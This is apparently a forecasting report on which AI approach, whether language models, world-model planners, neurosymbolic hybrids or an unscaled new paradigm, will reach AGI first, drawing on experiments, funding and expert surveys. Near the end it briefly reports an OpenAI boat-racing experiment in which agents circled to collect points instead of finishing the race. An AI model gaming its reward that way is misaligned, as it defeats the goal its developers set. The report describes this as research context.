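It is also unclear how much scaling will help. Assran and colleagues found that training V-JEPA 2 on eleven times as many videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point. Increasing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points. Together with longer training and better video quality, these changes raised the average from 84.2% to 88.2%, removing about a quarter of the errors. But these tests measure recognition of objects and actions, and nobody has published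 comparable results on how well such systems plan as they grow.

### Do language models learn world models anyway?

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if predicting text already produced a model of the world. Transformer describes two relevant experiments.

In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT-like model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid. They didn't show it the board or tell it the rules. By learning to predict the next move, it still developed a small world model, an internal representation of the state of the board that it used to play.

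In a more recent study, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions for New York City. The models predicted the directions almost perfectly, but the researchers found that the map of the city the models had learned was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible features.

The results differ partly because the studies tested different things. The Othello experiment shows that a model can keep track of the current situation, while the New York study tested whether everything the model had learned fits together into one correct map. Mistakes also show up sooner in Othello, because the board has only 64 squares and losing track of a disc soon leads to illegal moves. In a large city, a model can be wrong about a street that few routes use and still predict nearly every turn. Another possible reason is that driving directions are goal-directed data, much like the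 recordings that misled the simulated arm.

A faulty map is a bigger problem for a planner than for an imitator, because a planner has to predict what would happen on routes nobody has taken, while an imitator can repeat common ones. The New York result therefore supports LeCun's doubts about using a text predictor for planning. But the simulated arm experiment shows that a JEPA can fail in a similar way if its data is narrow.

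Both language experiments used models trained on a single kind of sequence, so they provide little evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The rules that Astra wrote down while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games are more relevant. They show that a language model can build a usable world model of a new situation, at least when the situation is a small game with fixed rules. They don't show that it can do the same for a physical task in an unfamiliar place, such as pouring coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

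### From robot arms to office work

Advocates of planning with learned world models think the method will extend to desk work, which makes up most of the cognitive work that counts toward AGI. Office workers divide a large goal, such as entering a new market, into smaller steps. Advocates suspect that language models do this unreliably because they model cause and effect poorly. VentureBeat reports that AMI Labs is working with the healthcare company Nabla to simulate how complex medical settings operate.

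To make this work, developers would have to replace the picture of the goal with another way of specifying it. A planner can measure how far a cup is from its destination, but it has no obvious way to measure how far a company is from being established in Brazil. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting world models with language models so that people can state goals in words. If the language model also divided the task into steps, it would be doing much of the planning.

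Systems that plan with learned world models have a better chance of leading when AI transforms the economy than of reaching AGI first. Construction, care, farming and manufacturing involve physical work, where trial and error is expensive and text is little help. Language models could automate office work by 2030, and robots that plan with world models could account for most of the growth after that.

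### What the money shows

Investors have put a lot of money into world models in 2026. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding to build*). Odyssey raised $310 million (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In September, former Genie researchers were reportedly in talks to raise up to $700 million for a startup, Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

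Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a useful signal for forecasts because investors lose money when they are wrong, but such bets can make sense even when success is very unlikely. AMI was worth about $4.5 billion, including the new money. If the company would be worth $1 trillion if its approach won and nothing otherwise, investors would break even with a less than 0.5% chance of winning, ignoring later dilution and the time they have to wait. If winning would make it worth only $100 billion, they would need a 4.5% chance.

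Investors can also make money without AI transforming the economy. World Labs raised money this year at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and in September it announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026). Inc. Russia reports that the price was $8.2 billion in stock. If the deal closes, someone who bought at $5 billion will have gained about 64%, before any dilution, from a company whose main product creates scenes to explore. The "world model" label also attracts money. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funds.

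The funding does show that LeCun's approach will get a serious test. LeBrun says that AMI starts with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI startup, can't release a product in three months. With a billion dollars, it can afford to do that research for some time. That would matter little if language models reached AGI in 2028, but much more if they stalled. The funding is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance that language models lead if AGI arrives after 2035, but to leave Greenblatt's 65% for the earlier years almost unchanged.

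## Are hybrids a separate outcome, or what language models are becoming?

A world-model planner that relies on a language model to interpret its goals is a hybrid. So is a language model that can't do its job without a proof checker. Most hybrids that work today are closer to the second kind, in which a language model makes the decisions and other software checks results, calculates or stores information. Forecasters can count these systems as language models or as hybrids, and that choice can affect the final percentage more than their beliefs about AI do.

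The best way to settle a particular case is to take a part away and see what happens. Developers have rarely done this.

### Language models with a proof checker

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs but doesn't choose a strategy. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and otherwise reports where the proof fails.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that connects Lean to Fable 5, an Anthropic language model used without further training. The theorem is fixed in advance so that the model can't replace it with an easier one. The model proposes steps, reads Lean's responses and tries again. It can also start copies of itself to try other strategies or prove intermediate results, then read their findings and decide which attempts to continue. The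 hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition, and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The team didn't test the model without Lean, or with Lean but without the rest of their software. Requena, Letson and colleagues came closer to such a test in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), building a simple prover one piece at a time. Most of the improvement came from showing the model its errors and giving it a record of its earlier attempts. Search tools helped less. *VERITAS* (2026) gives an example of useful feedback. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried to prove a theorem using a lemma that didn't exist, Lean rejected the name, and a search tool found a real lemma that worked.

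Lean does more than check finished proofs, but its use doesn't explain why provers have improved so much. According to Ganguly and colleagues, the minimal agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench, compared with 99.6% for EasyProver. Both used Lean, so the gain must have come from the model, the software around it or the amount of computing power.

Without Lean, a strong model would probably still find many of these proofs, but people would have to check them. Roughly this happened at the 2026 Olympiad, where the organizers graded the answers from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu's language model and gave it full marks, as HotNews.ro reported in *Premieră* (2026). The article doesn't mention whether the model used a proof checker while it worked. Losing Lean would matter much more in software verification, where the customer wants the proof itself. EasyProver proved or refuted all or nearly all of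 the statements in three established tests of such work. On a new set designed to be much harder, it proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about programs, with 30 minutes for each.

Geometry offers a cleaner test. Olympiad problems often require an extra point that isn't in the original diagram. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2, a language model suggests such points, and a symbolic engine works out everything that follows from them by fixed rules. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports these results on 50 problems:

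| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 16 |
| OpenAI's o1 alone | 0 |
| A Gemini reasoning model alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry2, with both parts | 42 |

This looks like a clear hybrid, although o1 and the Gemini model weren't the language models inside AlphaGeometry2. Ten months later, however, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) described a program that replaced the language model with simple rules of thumb for adding points. It solved 28 of 30 problems without any neural network. The original AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of the 30, and AlphaGeometry2 all of them. Most of these problems can therefore be solved without a language model, even though AlphaGeometry2 needed one.

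### Language models that call a planner or simulator

Some language models pass the calculation to another program. To use a planner, a model writes down the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal in a formal language. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the model translates the result back into ordinary language. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes Logic-LM, a system that handles logic puzzles in much the same way. It also discusses ChatGPT's connection to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored facts. ChatGPT alone might get the distance from Chicago to Tokyo wrong, but the extension turns the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha.

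In these systems, the outside program does the most important work and the language model mostly translates. But removing Wolfram Alpha would make little difference today, because a current model could write its own program to calculate the distance. A simulator of a chemical plant would be harder to replace, since it may depend on years of measurements that the model doesn't have.

Removing a component can also make a system more expensive without making it less capable. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus discusses a hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly 100 times less energy than the system it competed with. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for a specific purpose. But if similar savings carried over to ordinary work, a hybrid could earn the most money even though a plain language model could do the same jobs.

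### Networks that mix attention with state-space layers

A third kind of mixture combines different types of layers inside one neural network. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has 4 attention layers and 28 state-space layers. An attention layer needs more memory as the text gets longer, while a state-space layer keeps a summary of the earlier text that stays the same size. Jamba therefore needs about an eighth of the memory for earlier tokens that it would need if all 32 layers used attention.

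Both kinds of layer matter. Replacing the state-space layers with attention would greatly increase the computation needed to process long texts. A small model that AI21 trained without attention often failed to copy the format of the examples it was given, answering "Very Good" where the only options were "Positive" and "Negative".

Jamba has a hybrid architecture and would fail Manifold's test for a transformer. But it is still a language model, and it has no component that reasons with explicit rules. Calling it a hybrid in a forecast about paradigms would group it with AlphaGeometry2, even though the two have little in common.

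### The case for neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Gary Marcus has advocated it for 25 years and sees Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as vindication. After the agent's source code leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that a central file contained 3,167 lines of conventional code, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

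The leak shows that Anthropic uses a lot of ordinary software around its model, but not how much that software contributes. To find out, someone could run an old model inside the new software and a new model inside the old software, then compare the results. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the surrounding software can matter a lot, but the same software might do little for a much weaker model.

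Belle and Marcus make a broader argument. They think neural networks need too much data, struggle when conditions change, and can't easily incorporate what experts already know. A network also produces probabilities, so it can always give an answer that breaks a rule. This last point is the strongest, since a bank or an aircraft manufacturer may need a guarantee, and a checker like Lean can provide one. Their evidence on reasoning is weaker. It includes a 2022 study of planning and tests of 2025 models, and we can learn little from these about systems that now complete day-long software tasks. Belle and Marcus describe neurosymbolic methods as probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

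Yuan Cao, the co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a dense net, according to Transformer. More data and parameters make the net denser, but it always has small holes. Cao thinks people could come up with ideas such as number and entropy because they keep changing the concepts they think with. A language model can recombine what it has stored, but its weights are fixed after training. Cao therefore wants to add a symbolic structure whose concepts can change while the system is running. In the company's funding announcement, quoted in Coverager's *Unreasonable Labs raises $13.5 million*, Cao said that "LLMs alone cannot solve for scientific discovery".

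The company's butterfly-wing lattice is poor evidence for this, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar. As Transformer points out, scientists have published papers on such structures for decades, so the idea was probably in the training data of ordinary language models. The comparison doesn't prove that the two designs are equally good, since the people judging Claude's had no expertise. A better test would use a problem with no published solution, measure the printed objects, and run Unreasonable's platform both with and without its symbolic part.

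Mathematics is a bigger problem for Cao's argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent results produced by AI, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. That proof is hard to describe as retrieving what was already known. Cao could reply that many recent proofs used Lean, so they don't show what language models can do alone. But that reply works only if the models needed Lean to find the ideas, rather than to confirm them.

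Other researchers think adding symbols is a step backward. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. In the Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, he said that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". This is a good objection to a system whose developers write down the concepts of chemistry by hand, but it has less force against EasyProver, because Lean contains no strategy for any particular problem and a better model can use Lean without anyone rewriting it.

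### Evolutions and shifts

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, focuses on what happens after AGI, but it also offers a way to classify earlier changes to AI. It describes the current paradigm as training large transformers on human data, fine-tuning them in several stages, and then freezing their parameters. It calls an improvement an "evolution" if a large research community is already pursuing it with frontier-scale models. A "shift" is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or training method.

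Genewein and colleagues see "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm isn't enough for human-level AGI, and they think it will need to evolve in some ways. But most of the experts AISI interviewed expected continued scaling to be enough. The two groups disagree less if those experts assumed that developers would keep making improvements of this kind as they scaled.

Three possible additions to a language model show how the distinction works:

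- **Memory** is an evolution. Developers are already trying to give models nearly unlimited context and a working memory. Genewein and colleagues put continual learning in the same category, although Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough. An evolution can still be difficult.
- **Retrieval** is also an evolution. The model looks up information in an outside store instead of relying on what its weights contain, and developers can update the store without retraining the model.
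- **Built-in world models** could be either. The report treats better internal world models as part of the current paradigm's development, whether developers add them or they emerge from training. But it lists "explicit representations of world models" as a possible shift.

The report doesn't say how explicit a world model has to be. The rules Astra wrote down during the ARC-AGI-3 games were explicit, but an ordinary language model produced them. If Google merges a world model with Gemini in one network, as Hassabis wants, that would probably be an evolution of language models. A separately trained planner such as a JEPA, with a language model attached to take instructions, looks more like a shift.

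State-space designs such as Mamba are listed among the evolutions of language models because they could let models process very long texts with less computation. By this standard, Jamba belongs with language models.

One weakness of the distinction is that it depends partly on what researchers are doing. Training by reinforcement learning from the start, as David Silver proposes, currently counts as a shift, but the same design could count as an evolution if Google and OpenAI each assigned a thousand people to it. The categories are therefore more useful for judging how surprising a development would be than for deciding which paradigm won.

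### How the boundary changes the estimate

As an example, we can assume that the first transformative system will match one of five descriptions, each with a probability of 20%. A narrow definition of "language model" covers only text-trained transformers that work without any other essential component, while a wide one covers any system whose decisions go through a text-trained network, whatever layers and tools it has.

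| First transformative system | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer that reasons in words and needs no other program | Language model | Language model |
| A language model that writes programs and relies on running them | Hybrid | Language model |
| A language model that relies on a proof checker or simulator to reject bad ideas | Hybrid | Language model |
| A text-trained network with mostly state-space layers and an outside memory | Hybrid | Language model |
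| A language model that takes instructions and a world-model planner that chooses the actions | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| **Probability of a hybrid** | **80%** | **20%** |

The estimate for hybrids changes by 60 percentage points, even though the forecast of what will be built stays the same. Equal weights make this gap large, but unequal weights can produce one too. If the first description gets 50%, the last gets 20%, and the other three get 10% each, hybrids have a 50% chance under the narrow definition and 20% under the wide one. The gap always equals the total probability of the systems whose label is in dispute.

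Real definitions differ in this way. Marcus counts ChatGPT's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic because running a program means relying on symbols. His paper with Belle leaves open whether a Python interpreter should count in the same way as a logic solver. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a stricter definition. It excludes ordinary retrieval and tool use, but includes systems that produce something like a query or program for a symbolic component to execute or check. That definition would include EasyProver but not a model that only searches the web.

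Teams of agents could need their own category. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat systems of cooperating, specialized agents as a different paradigm from scaling a single model, and cite Codex and Claude Code as early examples. But EasyProver's hundreds of agents are all the same model, so the new category might only distinguish one copy of a language model from several.

The wide definition is more useful for predicting which paradigm will dominate. A company that is good at training language models can add Lean, a code interpreter or a memory without starting over, as EasyProver's use of an unmodified model shows. It would be in a much weaker position if the important decisions moved to a planner that a rival had spent years training. On this view, the hybrids in the last row of the table are the main ones that count as a separate outcome, and most of the others are what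 language models are becoming.

The choice of definition also affects how to read existing forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt uses a broad definition of language models in his 65% forecast. If 40% of the systems it covers needed a checker or another outside program, a reader with the narrow definition would move 26 points to hybrids and leave language models with 39%. Forecasters could avoid this ambiguity by giving a probability for each description of a system and letting readers apply the labels.

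## How likely is an approach that nobody has yet scaled up?

A new approach is the hardest of the four candidates to assess, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. A simple formula based on how often new paradigms have appeared in the past gives about a 50% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will arrive by 2035. The chance that it also overtakes language models by then is lower, since a new method takes time to mature and may improve language models instead of replacing them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the switch from language models could be very sudden, but much of his case rests on intuition.

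### A forecast from age alone

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AGI need not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so his central estimate for the next advance of that size is nine more years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his estimate is sixteen years.

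The formula behind these figures takes only a few steps. Suppose a paradigm is T years old, and today is equally likely to be any moment in its total lifetime. Its successor arrives within the next t years if the total lifetime is shorter than T + t. In that case, more than T/(T + t) of the lifetime has already passed. Every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability is

P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

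Setting P to 1/4 gives 4t = T + t, or t = T/3. That is 3 years for transformers and a little over 5 for deep learning. Alexander emphasizes these early dates because they are about when people who believe in language models expect AGI. He thinks that even someone who believes AGI needs a breakthrough of this size should see a 25% chance of getting one within three to five years.

Setting P to 3/4 gives t = 3T, or 27 years for transformers. The formula therefore gives a 50% chance that the next comparable advance will come between 2029 and 2053, and a 25% chance that it will come later.

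### What the formula assumes

The formula works only for someone who knows the paradigm's age and nothing else relevant to how long it will last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the formula also follows, at least approximately, when the chance of ending in any given year is constant but unknown. Further information, such as the lifetimes of similar things, generally makes the formula wrong.

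The physicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of reasoning. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott also made predictions for 44 plays running in New York, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% range. But that range is very wide. As Bostrom explains in *The Doomsday Argument*, it runs from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times the age, which gives transformers between about three more months and 351 more years.

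Bostrom objects that people usually know more about a thing than its age. For example, a terrorist with explosives in a truck outside Stonehenge shouldn't expect it to last another few thousand years. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the rule for cases of real ignorance. They argue that a visitor who knows nothing about geysers should be more surprised to see one stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. They also discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that people without data should get some.

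Alexander's own list of landmarks provides some data for AI. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network. Transformers took another seven years, chatbots trained on human feedback five more, and models that reason step by step another two. The formula doesn't include these gaps. They are getting shorter, which could mean that research is speeding up, or just that smaller advances look like landmarks when they are recent.

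The choice of starting event changes the answer a lot:

| Start of the clock | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 82% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 69% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 50% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 36% |
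| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 13% |

These figures are consistent because each row describes an advance of a different size. The transformer row suits someone like LeCun, who expects the successor to keep deep learning but drop language models. One of the rows below it would suit someone who expects a bigger departure from current methods. Nobody knows in advance how big a departure AGI requires.

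Counting years also treats 2018 and 2026 as equally productive, although far more people work on AI now. Bostrom describes a possible correction for applying Gott's rule to the survival of humanity, which is to count births instead of years because the population has grown. A forecaster could likewise count researcher-years. If the number of researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and keeps growing at that rate, they will match the effort of the past nine years in only 3.2 years, and the 25% point falls from 3 years to 1.3.

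Alexander prefers to count in ordinary years because he thinks the growth in research and the increasing difficulty of making discoveries usually cancel out. But AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI itself may start to contribute, so he expects the next paradigm to arrive sooner than the formula implies. He therefore calls the formula a useful upper bound on the wait.

According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the number of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from near zero in 2011 to 5.58 million in 2025. Much of this growth may be irrelevant. A project that connects a language model to a calendar, for example, doesn't bring a replacement for language models any closer. If the success of language models has drawn researchers away from alternatives, a replacement could take longer to arrive than Alexander estimates.

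### From arrival to dominance

A new paradigm can exist for decades before it becomes dominant. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but according to Transformer, researchers had mostly turned to hand-written rules by 1971. The transformer architecture took only five years to go from invention to ChatGPT, which Alexander considers its first commercial success. He thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and that a lab could now give a promising method enough computing power almost immediately.

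That would shorten the delay, but a new method needs more than computing power. World models lack suitable recordings, and a system that learns by trial and error needs somewhere to practice. The new method might also improve language models instead of replacing them, as step-by-step reasoning did.

To see roughly how much these two conditions matter, suppose a new paradigm needs three years to mature, and half of all advances as big as the transformer would replace language models. To lead by 2035, the new paradigm would have to arrive within six years. The formula gives this a 40% chance (6 ÷ 15), so its chance of leading is 20%. That would rise to 24% if maturing took only one year. It would fall to 8% if maturing still took three years but only one such advance in five replaced language models. The inputs are invented, but the results suggest that the outcome depends more on whether language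 models can absorb the next big idea than on how quickly companies can scale it up.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that AI researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple "core of intelligence", which Byrnes doesn't think language models could incorporate. He argues that the human brain proves this core exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm everywhere. The design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

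People also learn new tasks with little preparation. Someone using an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot can get much better within hours by trying the controls, without a huge set of examples collected beforehand. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to do the same, while developers of language models would probably start a research project for each new kind of work.

He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves them weak where people have written little. His test of AGI-level ability, which is much harder than most benchmarks, is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He believes language models will never succeed at projects like this, even with more reinforcement learning and better tools, and so won't scale to superintelligence.

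He guesses that under the new paradigm, a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. Once the new paradigm did anything impressive, getting to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years.

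The last estimate follows from how Byrnes expects such a system to learn. A language model can sound knowledgeable early because it copies knowledgeable people. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until its learning algorithm was nearly complete. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which started from random play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than any human then took little extra work. He can't think of an obstacle that would stop a brain-like AI from reaching superintelligence but still let it do impressive work.

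If he is right, forecasters will get almost no warning, because the winning method could be an obscure research topic two years before it overtakes everything else and would not show up in investment or benchmark scores.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, who gives language models a 65% chance if AGI arrives before 2035, doesn't rule out a new paradigm, but he disagrees with Byrnes about how it would arrive. In his reply, he argued that developers would build a weaker version before they knew the most efficient way to copy what the brain does. They could combine this version with language models, so progress would speed up without a sudden leap.

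He also expects the first useful version to need enormous computing power. It might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time. Someone with a large cluster of chips would use the same ideas to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. In that case, the large AI companies would have a good chance of leading the new paradigm too.

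Greenblatt interprets the history of Go differently. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero took 25 hours to go from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. But Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the range of human ability, and earlier programs got fairly close to the best players using human games and rules of thumb. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, even with a method like AlphaZero's.

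Byrnes answered that imitation could make a brain-like system worse. When a person hears a colleague say something puzzling, they ask what it means. A part of the brain that made them repeat the sentence in similar situations would get in the way of understanding it. Byrnes distinguishes this copying from predicting what the colleague would say, which is useful. He also doubts that developers could add pieces of the brain to a language model one by one, because he thinks the cortex does the crucial work and language model developers already know about the other useful parts.

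Another reader argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain must contain many innovations that were useful separately. The reader concluded that a partial copy of the brain should be useful too. Byrnes replied that a partial copy might do something, but nothing that language models can't already do. He starts counting his 0 to 30 person-years only when the new system does something that language models can't.

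### Evidence and intuition

The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view is that people learn from far less text than language models do, using brains that need about as much power as a light bulb. A more efficient way to learn is therefore possible, but it may not run well on computer chips, and researchers may not find it soon. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and still disagree about what its layers do.

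The estimate of one gaming card is much less certain. Byrnes estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². One of his readers used a rough estimate of 3 × 10²³ calculations for a human brain over a lifetime, which is 15 times as many. Nobody knows which calculations in the brain matter for intelligence, so both figures could be far off.

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is mostly intuition. It depends on how many separate problems remain once the central idea works, and no working example exists to examine. Greenblatt has better historical evidence for gradual progress, but Go is only one game and a new kind of AI could behave differently. His belief that developers could mix the new method with imitation is also untested, although the original AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself.

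There is more evidence about the limits of language models, and recent results have made Byrnes's position harder to defend. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes said he supposed he would have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He no longer says they will plateau, since a chess program can improve at chess forever without learning to do anything else. But he still expects them to struggle with tasks far from anything in their training data. OpenAI's agents now complete many short research tasks without help. This makes it harder to treat language models as just another research tool, as Byrnes does, but it doesn't show that they could invent a new paradigm or build a large company alone.

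Early signs of a new paradigm can also be misleading. In 2025 a small system called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did well on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles with only 27 million parameters and 1,000 training examples. The forum post *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* gave about a 75% chance that an architecture from this line of research would match GPT-4's language abilities by February 1, 2026, with at most a tenth of its parameters. One commenter put the chance at 10%. ARC Prize then found that the system did about as well with a transformer in place of its special architecture, and the post's author lowered the forecast. Much of the apparent efficiency came from the system's training, which included many rotated and recolored copies of each puzzle.

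Byrnes said in 2025 that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody knows.

### Learning without human data

David Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is the best-funded attempt to build something close to what Byrnes describes. According to Fortune (2026), Silver was often considered one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning and argued that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his investors Huang and Lin of Sequoia call the planned system a "superlearner" that would act in a world designed to teach it, observe the results, and learn everything from motor skills to scientific discoveries.

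AlphaZero is the main evidence that this can work. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without studying any human games. But chess, unlike most work, has a perfect simulator, because the rules are known, and a clear result at the end. A simulated laboratory contains only the physics its designers programmed. A superlearner could rediscover those laws there, but to find new ones it would have to run real experiments, which are slow and expensive.

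Language is another difficulty, because an AI would need a human language to do most office work, and the quickest way to learn one is from human text. Huang and Lin hope that a superlearner could reinvent language, and there is some precedent. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, and in a 2017 experiment simulated agents that had to cooperate developed symbols with consistent meanings. But an AI that knew only its own language couldn't read a contract or answer a customer. Silver might therefore end up with a system that learns to think through experience and to communicate through imitation, which a forecaster could call either a new approach or a hybrid.

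The system also needs the right goal. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. A superlearner trained without human data would not start with those values, so even a very capable one might take longer to become safe enough to sell.

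Byrnes and Silver both expect AI that learns from experience to beat AI that learns by imitation. But if Byrnes is right about how little computing power it needs, a small group could build such an AI before Silver's billion-dollar company does.

### The search inside large laboratories

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the current era of AI in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that showed how much scale could achieve. He now thinks scale is no longer the main source of progress. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer).

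This is a forecast about where progress will come from, and research could also improve language models. OpenAI credited its faster progress in pretraining in 2026 partly to long-term research, which fits that possibility.

Large companies are already looking at alternatives. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced a plan to build huge models that simulate the world, and Meta later recruited Tim Brooks, who had led that effort. Microsoft is working on models that generate video game environments as people play. These projects could be worth their cost without replacing language models, and some could easily become parts of language models.

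Alexander nevertheless predicts that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try ideas they "already have lying around". Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate.

The laboratories already fund small research projects on unproven approaches, but they may be less willing to use those approaches in their largest training runs. A company whose customers want a better language model next quarter has little reason to devote most of its chips to an unproven rival. When OpenAI's progress in pretraining slowed recently, for example, the company turned to methods it could add to its existing models.

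Even without a stall, a laboratory can switch approaches because a competitor has something better. DeepMind had bet heavily on reinforcement learning when OpenAI worked out how to scale transformers and sell them. After ChatGPT's success, Google's researchers changed direction and rushed to catch up. Ineffable or AMI Labs could have the same effect on today's leaders.

Alexander's confidence in a quick recovery is harder to justify. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes how aircraft kept getting faster, first as turbojets replaced propellers and later with ramjets. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the speed record still stands. AI companies have much stronger incentives to find a successor, but funding doesn't guarantee that a better idea will be ready when they need it.

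One of Byrnes's readers estimated about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress stalled. The reader reasoned that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's thinking already cost only around $200,000 each, and might cost $30,000 in five years. A 20% chance is substantial for a method nobody has identified, but it also means that a stall would probably delay AGI by much more than a few months.

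## How have earlier forecasts about AI approaches turned out?

Some forecasts about which approaches to AI will succeed are now old enough to compare with events, though forecasts about paradigms that don't exist yet can't be checked. Predictions that language models couldn't do some particular thing have a poor record, especially in mathematics. Most predictions about which approach will reach AGI are still unresolved, and several well-known ones are too vague to score.

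### What experts favored in 2012 and 2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, two philosophers asked four groups of experts about machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers. The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to building such a machine. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 options. These came out on top:

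| Rank | Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| 2= | Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| 2= | Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| 4 | Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| 5 | Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| 6 | Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| 7 | Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| 8 | A method that is completely unknown today | 32.5% |

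Logic-based systems got 21.3% and robotics 4.1%, while 17.8% thought that no method would ever contribute.

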